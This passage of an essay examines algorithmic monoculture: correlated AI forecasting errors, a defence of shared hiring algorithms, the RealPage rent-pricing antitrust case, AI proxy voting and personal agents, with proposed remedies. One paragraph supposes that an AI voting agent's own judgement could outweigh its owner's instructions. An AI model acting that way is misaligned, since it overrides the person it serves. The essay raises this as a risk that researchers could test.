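Averaging k equally accurate advisers whose errors have correlation r is as accurate as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Three advisers with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 Spiro gives, and adding more models like them would never bring the figure above 1.3. Part of the correlation is bad luck, though, because if everyone sensibly gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they are all wrong by the same amount.

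Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, and after accounting for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

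Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to influence. Their combined forecasts had a Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they were informed principals, with little reason to accept the agent's recommendation. A board that knows much less than its adviser has more reason to accept what the adviser recommends.

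Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, people's average errors on five topics closely resembled the models'. Five topics are too few to prove much, but the resemblance suggests the models learned familiar human biases from their training data. An owner who consults such a model may get confident support for a mistake she was already making.

### A defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that several common objections to monoculture are weak. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the two hiring firms, so he knows the case against monoculture well.

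Critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it ranks low will never find a job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms still have the same number of jobs to fill. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. If they share a ranking, the first firm hires the top applicant and the second hires the next. If rankings are random, each applicant has a one in three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. A shared algorithm might exclude a particular group, but separate algorithms can do that too, and investigators may find discrimination more easily when every result comes from one ranking.

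A second worry is about people's power to improve their prospects. Some think a shared algorithm gives applicants too few chances to try again, while others think it gives them a single system to game. Hedden and Raghavan find reasons of this kind both for and against a shared algorithm. When firms use separate algorithms, for instance, people who send more applications do better, which favours those with more time and money.

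Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. Suppose a good packaging supplier happens to deliver its first few orders late. If every warehouse company learns from the same records, they may all drop the supplier and never discover their mistake. If the companies form five groups with separate records, one group may have better luck and stay with the supplier. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared pool of experience is more likely than several separate pools to leave people wrong about which of two options is better.

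Hedden and Raghavan's main answer is to combine many algorithms into one. In simulations of hiring with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose the best workers. Separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. They concede that building such a combination may be impractical. Competition also helps, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom all the others have overlooked. They cite a proof that, if firms can choose their own methods, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. That guarantee isn't very comforting, but Hedden and Raghavan expect the usual loss to be much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a limit on the loss in a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk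 there.

Their defence works best for hiring, where only one firm can employ each person. It doesn't apply to shareholder votes, because 20 funds can all vote for the same bad director. It also barely addresses control. An algorithm that combined everyone's information might make excellent decisions, but whoever ran it would have real authority over all the firms that followed it.

### The landlords who shared a program

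Everyone can also make the same choice at once when setting prices. RealPage sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations. The landlords own their buildings, compete for tenants and can reject the software's advice. According to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in and around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

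ProPublica reported in 2022 that RealPage was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of its recommendations, though RealPage has disputed figures that high. Even a 90% acceptance rate wouldn't prove that landlords had lost control, since they would also accept most of the advice if it was good for their profits.

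The federal government sued in 2024. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) summarises the complaint as alleging that the software used private information from competing landlords and aligned their pricing. A landlord who sets rents alone has to worry that a rival will undercut her, but a program that has data from both and advises both can recommend that neither cuts the rent.

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that pricing software raised rents by about $25 a month ($300 a year) for each apartment priced with it. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated an average of $70 a month ($840 a year). Both estimates depend on assumptions about what landlords would have charged if they had competed normally. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that the software made rents respond faster to the market, including by falling when demand was weak.

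RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026. The department said that competing companies must make independent pricing decisions. RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

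Some landlords settled too. Greystar, one of the largest in the country, reached a $7 million settlement with several states and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents. A court approved its separate federal settlement in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). By July the court had also issued a final judgment concerning the landlord LivCor (Mealey's, 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*). North Carolina's case was ongoing in May.

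It is unclear how much the settlement will change. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said the Justice Department had accepted the legality of its product changes, many of which it had been making for over a year, according to Multifamily Executive's *RealPage, DOJ Reach Settlement Over Revenue Management Software*. In *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) called the settlement's goals right in theory but criticized its terms.

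The settlement restricts what data landlords share, but they can still use the same adviser. If one program gives thousands of landlords similar advice based on public data, their rents could still move together without anyone sharing confidential data. The case also shows that a monoculture can do harm even when its advice isn't mistaken. If the allegations were right, the advice served the landlords well, so they had little reason to overrule it, even though tenants paid higher rents as a result.

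### Shareholder votes recommended by AI

Shareholders relied on the same few advisers long before AI. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business of advising American fund managers on how to vote. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using such firms and adopted its own AI system, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies. The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to the portfolio managers.

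This could make voting more independent, because a large fund manager no longer relies on the same two advisers as everyone else. But if many managers built similar systems on the same model, they would again share an adviser. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than shared reliance on ISS or Glass Lewis, which publish their voting guidelines. If 30% of the votes at the warehouse company followed one model's recommendation, opponents would need more than 71% of the remaining votes to defeat it.

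A large asset manager could easily afford to keep real authority over its votes. If 3,000 meetings had eight votes each and a person spent 20 minutes on every vote, the work would take 8,000 hours a year. Even if all the meetings fell within three months, about 17 full-time people could do it, which is a small expense for a firm that manages trillions of dollars.

AI could help small shareholders more, since most of them don't vote at all. A saver who cared about drivers could tell her AI agent to vote against boards that treat them badly. But the model's own judgement might outweigh her instructions, so that they hardly changed how the agent voted. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same proposals but different instructions and counting how often their votes differed.

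### Personal agents from a few suppliers

A personal agent is an AI agent that works for one person, for example by comparing insurance policies, booking deliveries or voting her shares. It is only an adviser as long as it asks before acting, but its owner will probably let it handle small matters alone. If a few companies supply agents to millions of people, one supplier's default settings could affect more purchases than any company board's decision.

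Experiments by Ballestero and colleagues suggest another problem. The researchers gave people and 16 language models open prompts, such as naming a letter of the alphabet or a city. Some participants had to match another participant's answer, and others had to give a different one. When the goal was to match, pairs of people gave the same answer 31% of the time, and pairs of copies of the same model did so 72% of the time. When the goal was to differ, people still gave the same answer 4% of the time and the models 27%. Pairing different models reduced both of the models' figures, but the overall pattern remained.

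The models' written reasoning often described the right strategy, such as choosing something obscure, but two copies still tended to choose the same obscure thing. Telling a model that it faced a copy of itself made little difference. The models did better when Ballestero and colleagues gave them different personas or told them to write a long list of answers and pick one at random.

Suppose 10,000 households let copies of one agent choose among 24 delivery slots, and any two agents choose the same slot 27% of the time. The most popular slot would then have at least 2,700 households, compared with about 417 if they were spread evenly. The warehouse would be overwhelmed for an hour and then nearly idle. A booking system that shows which slots are full would easily solve this. Agents that all sell the same shares or cancel the same insurance on the same morning would do more damage, and there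 is no equivalent system to spread out those decisions.

### Would competing advisers help?

Consulting a second adviser from another company may only slightly improve the chance of catching an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 models from five families, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models.

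If two advisers each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 20% and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing p to 15% and leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%. A company should therefore look first for accurate advisers and then for ones that make different mistakes. It might gain more from an adviser with different information, such as a dispatcher who knows the local roads, than from another model trained on much the same text.

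A second adviser is most useful when it disagrees with the first. In the Colombian test, the majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but on most of those at least one model had the right answer. A board would miss that answer if it only counted votes, but might find it by investigating the disagreement. Boards can also ask each adviser about a claim and its opposite. An adviser that agrees both that depot A costs less per parcel than depot B and that it costs more must be wrong at least once. Gorbett and colleagues use this method to find shared errors without knowing the right answers, though it can't expose advisers that consistently give the same wrong answer.

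### Loyalty, independent judgement and disclosure

Advisers could also have a legal duty to put their users first, as lawyers do. An adviser that secretly favoured motors from its supplier's business partners would breach that duty. In the depot example, raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the board's expected gain from $9.05 million to about $9.9 million. But loyal advisers can still all make the same mistake, and their users have less reason to check them. Loyalty to users also doesn't protect outsiders, since a program that was perfectly loyal to every landlord might recommend even higher rents.

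Deciding before seeing the advice does more for independence. Suppose the boards of the 100 companies each write down their own answer first, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the adviser. When the shared adviser errs, about 90 boards will disagree with it and have a reason to investigate. Fewer would disagree if, as Spiro suspects, AI models make the same mistakes as people. Directors who have done their own work beforehand are also less likely to approve the recommendation just because the meeting is about to end. But writing down an answer takes time, so boards should save this method for large decisions such as a new depot or a merger.

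A company can't use any of these methods to learn how many others follow the same adviser. A regulator could find out by requiring companies to report which models they use for important decisions, whether the supplier also receives data from competitors, and how often people overrule the advice. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Ballestero and colleagues quote, said a company can't call its AI governance mature if nobody asks whether its tools help it coordinate with competitors. Most companies couldn't answer that question without information from their supplier.

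A public list of who uses which model might help hackers choose a target or encourage companies to copy one another, so the detailed reports should probably go to the regulator in confidence. The regulator could publish the totals. If 60 of the 100 companies that deliver hospital supplies relied on one model, the regulator could require some of them to keep a tested alternative ready. It could also require the model's supplier to release updates in stages, as robot makers can.
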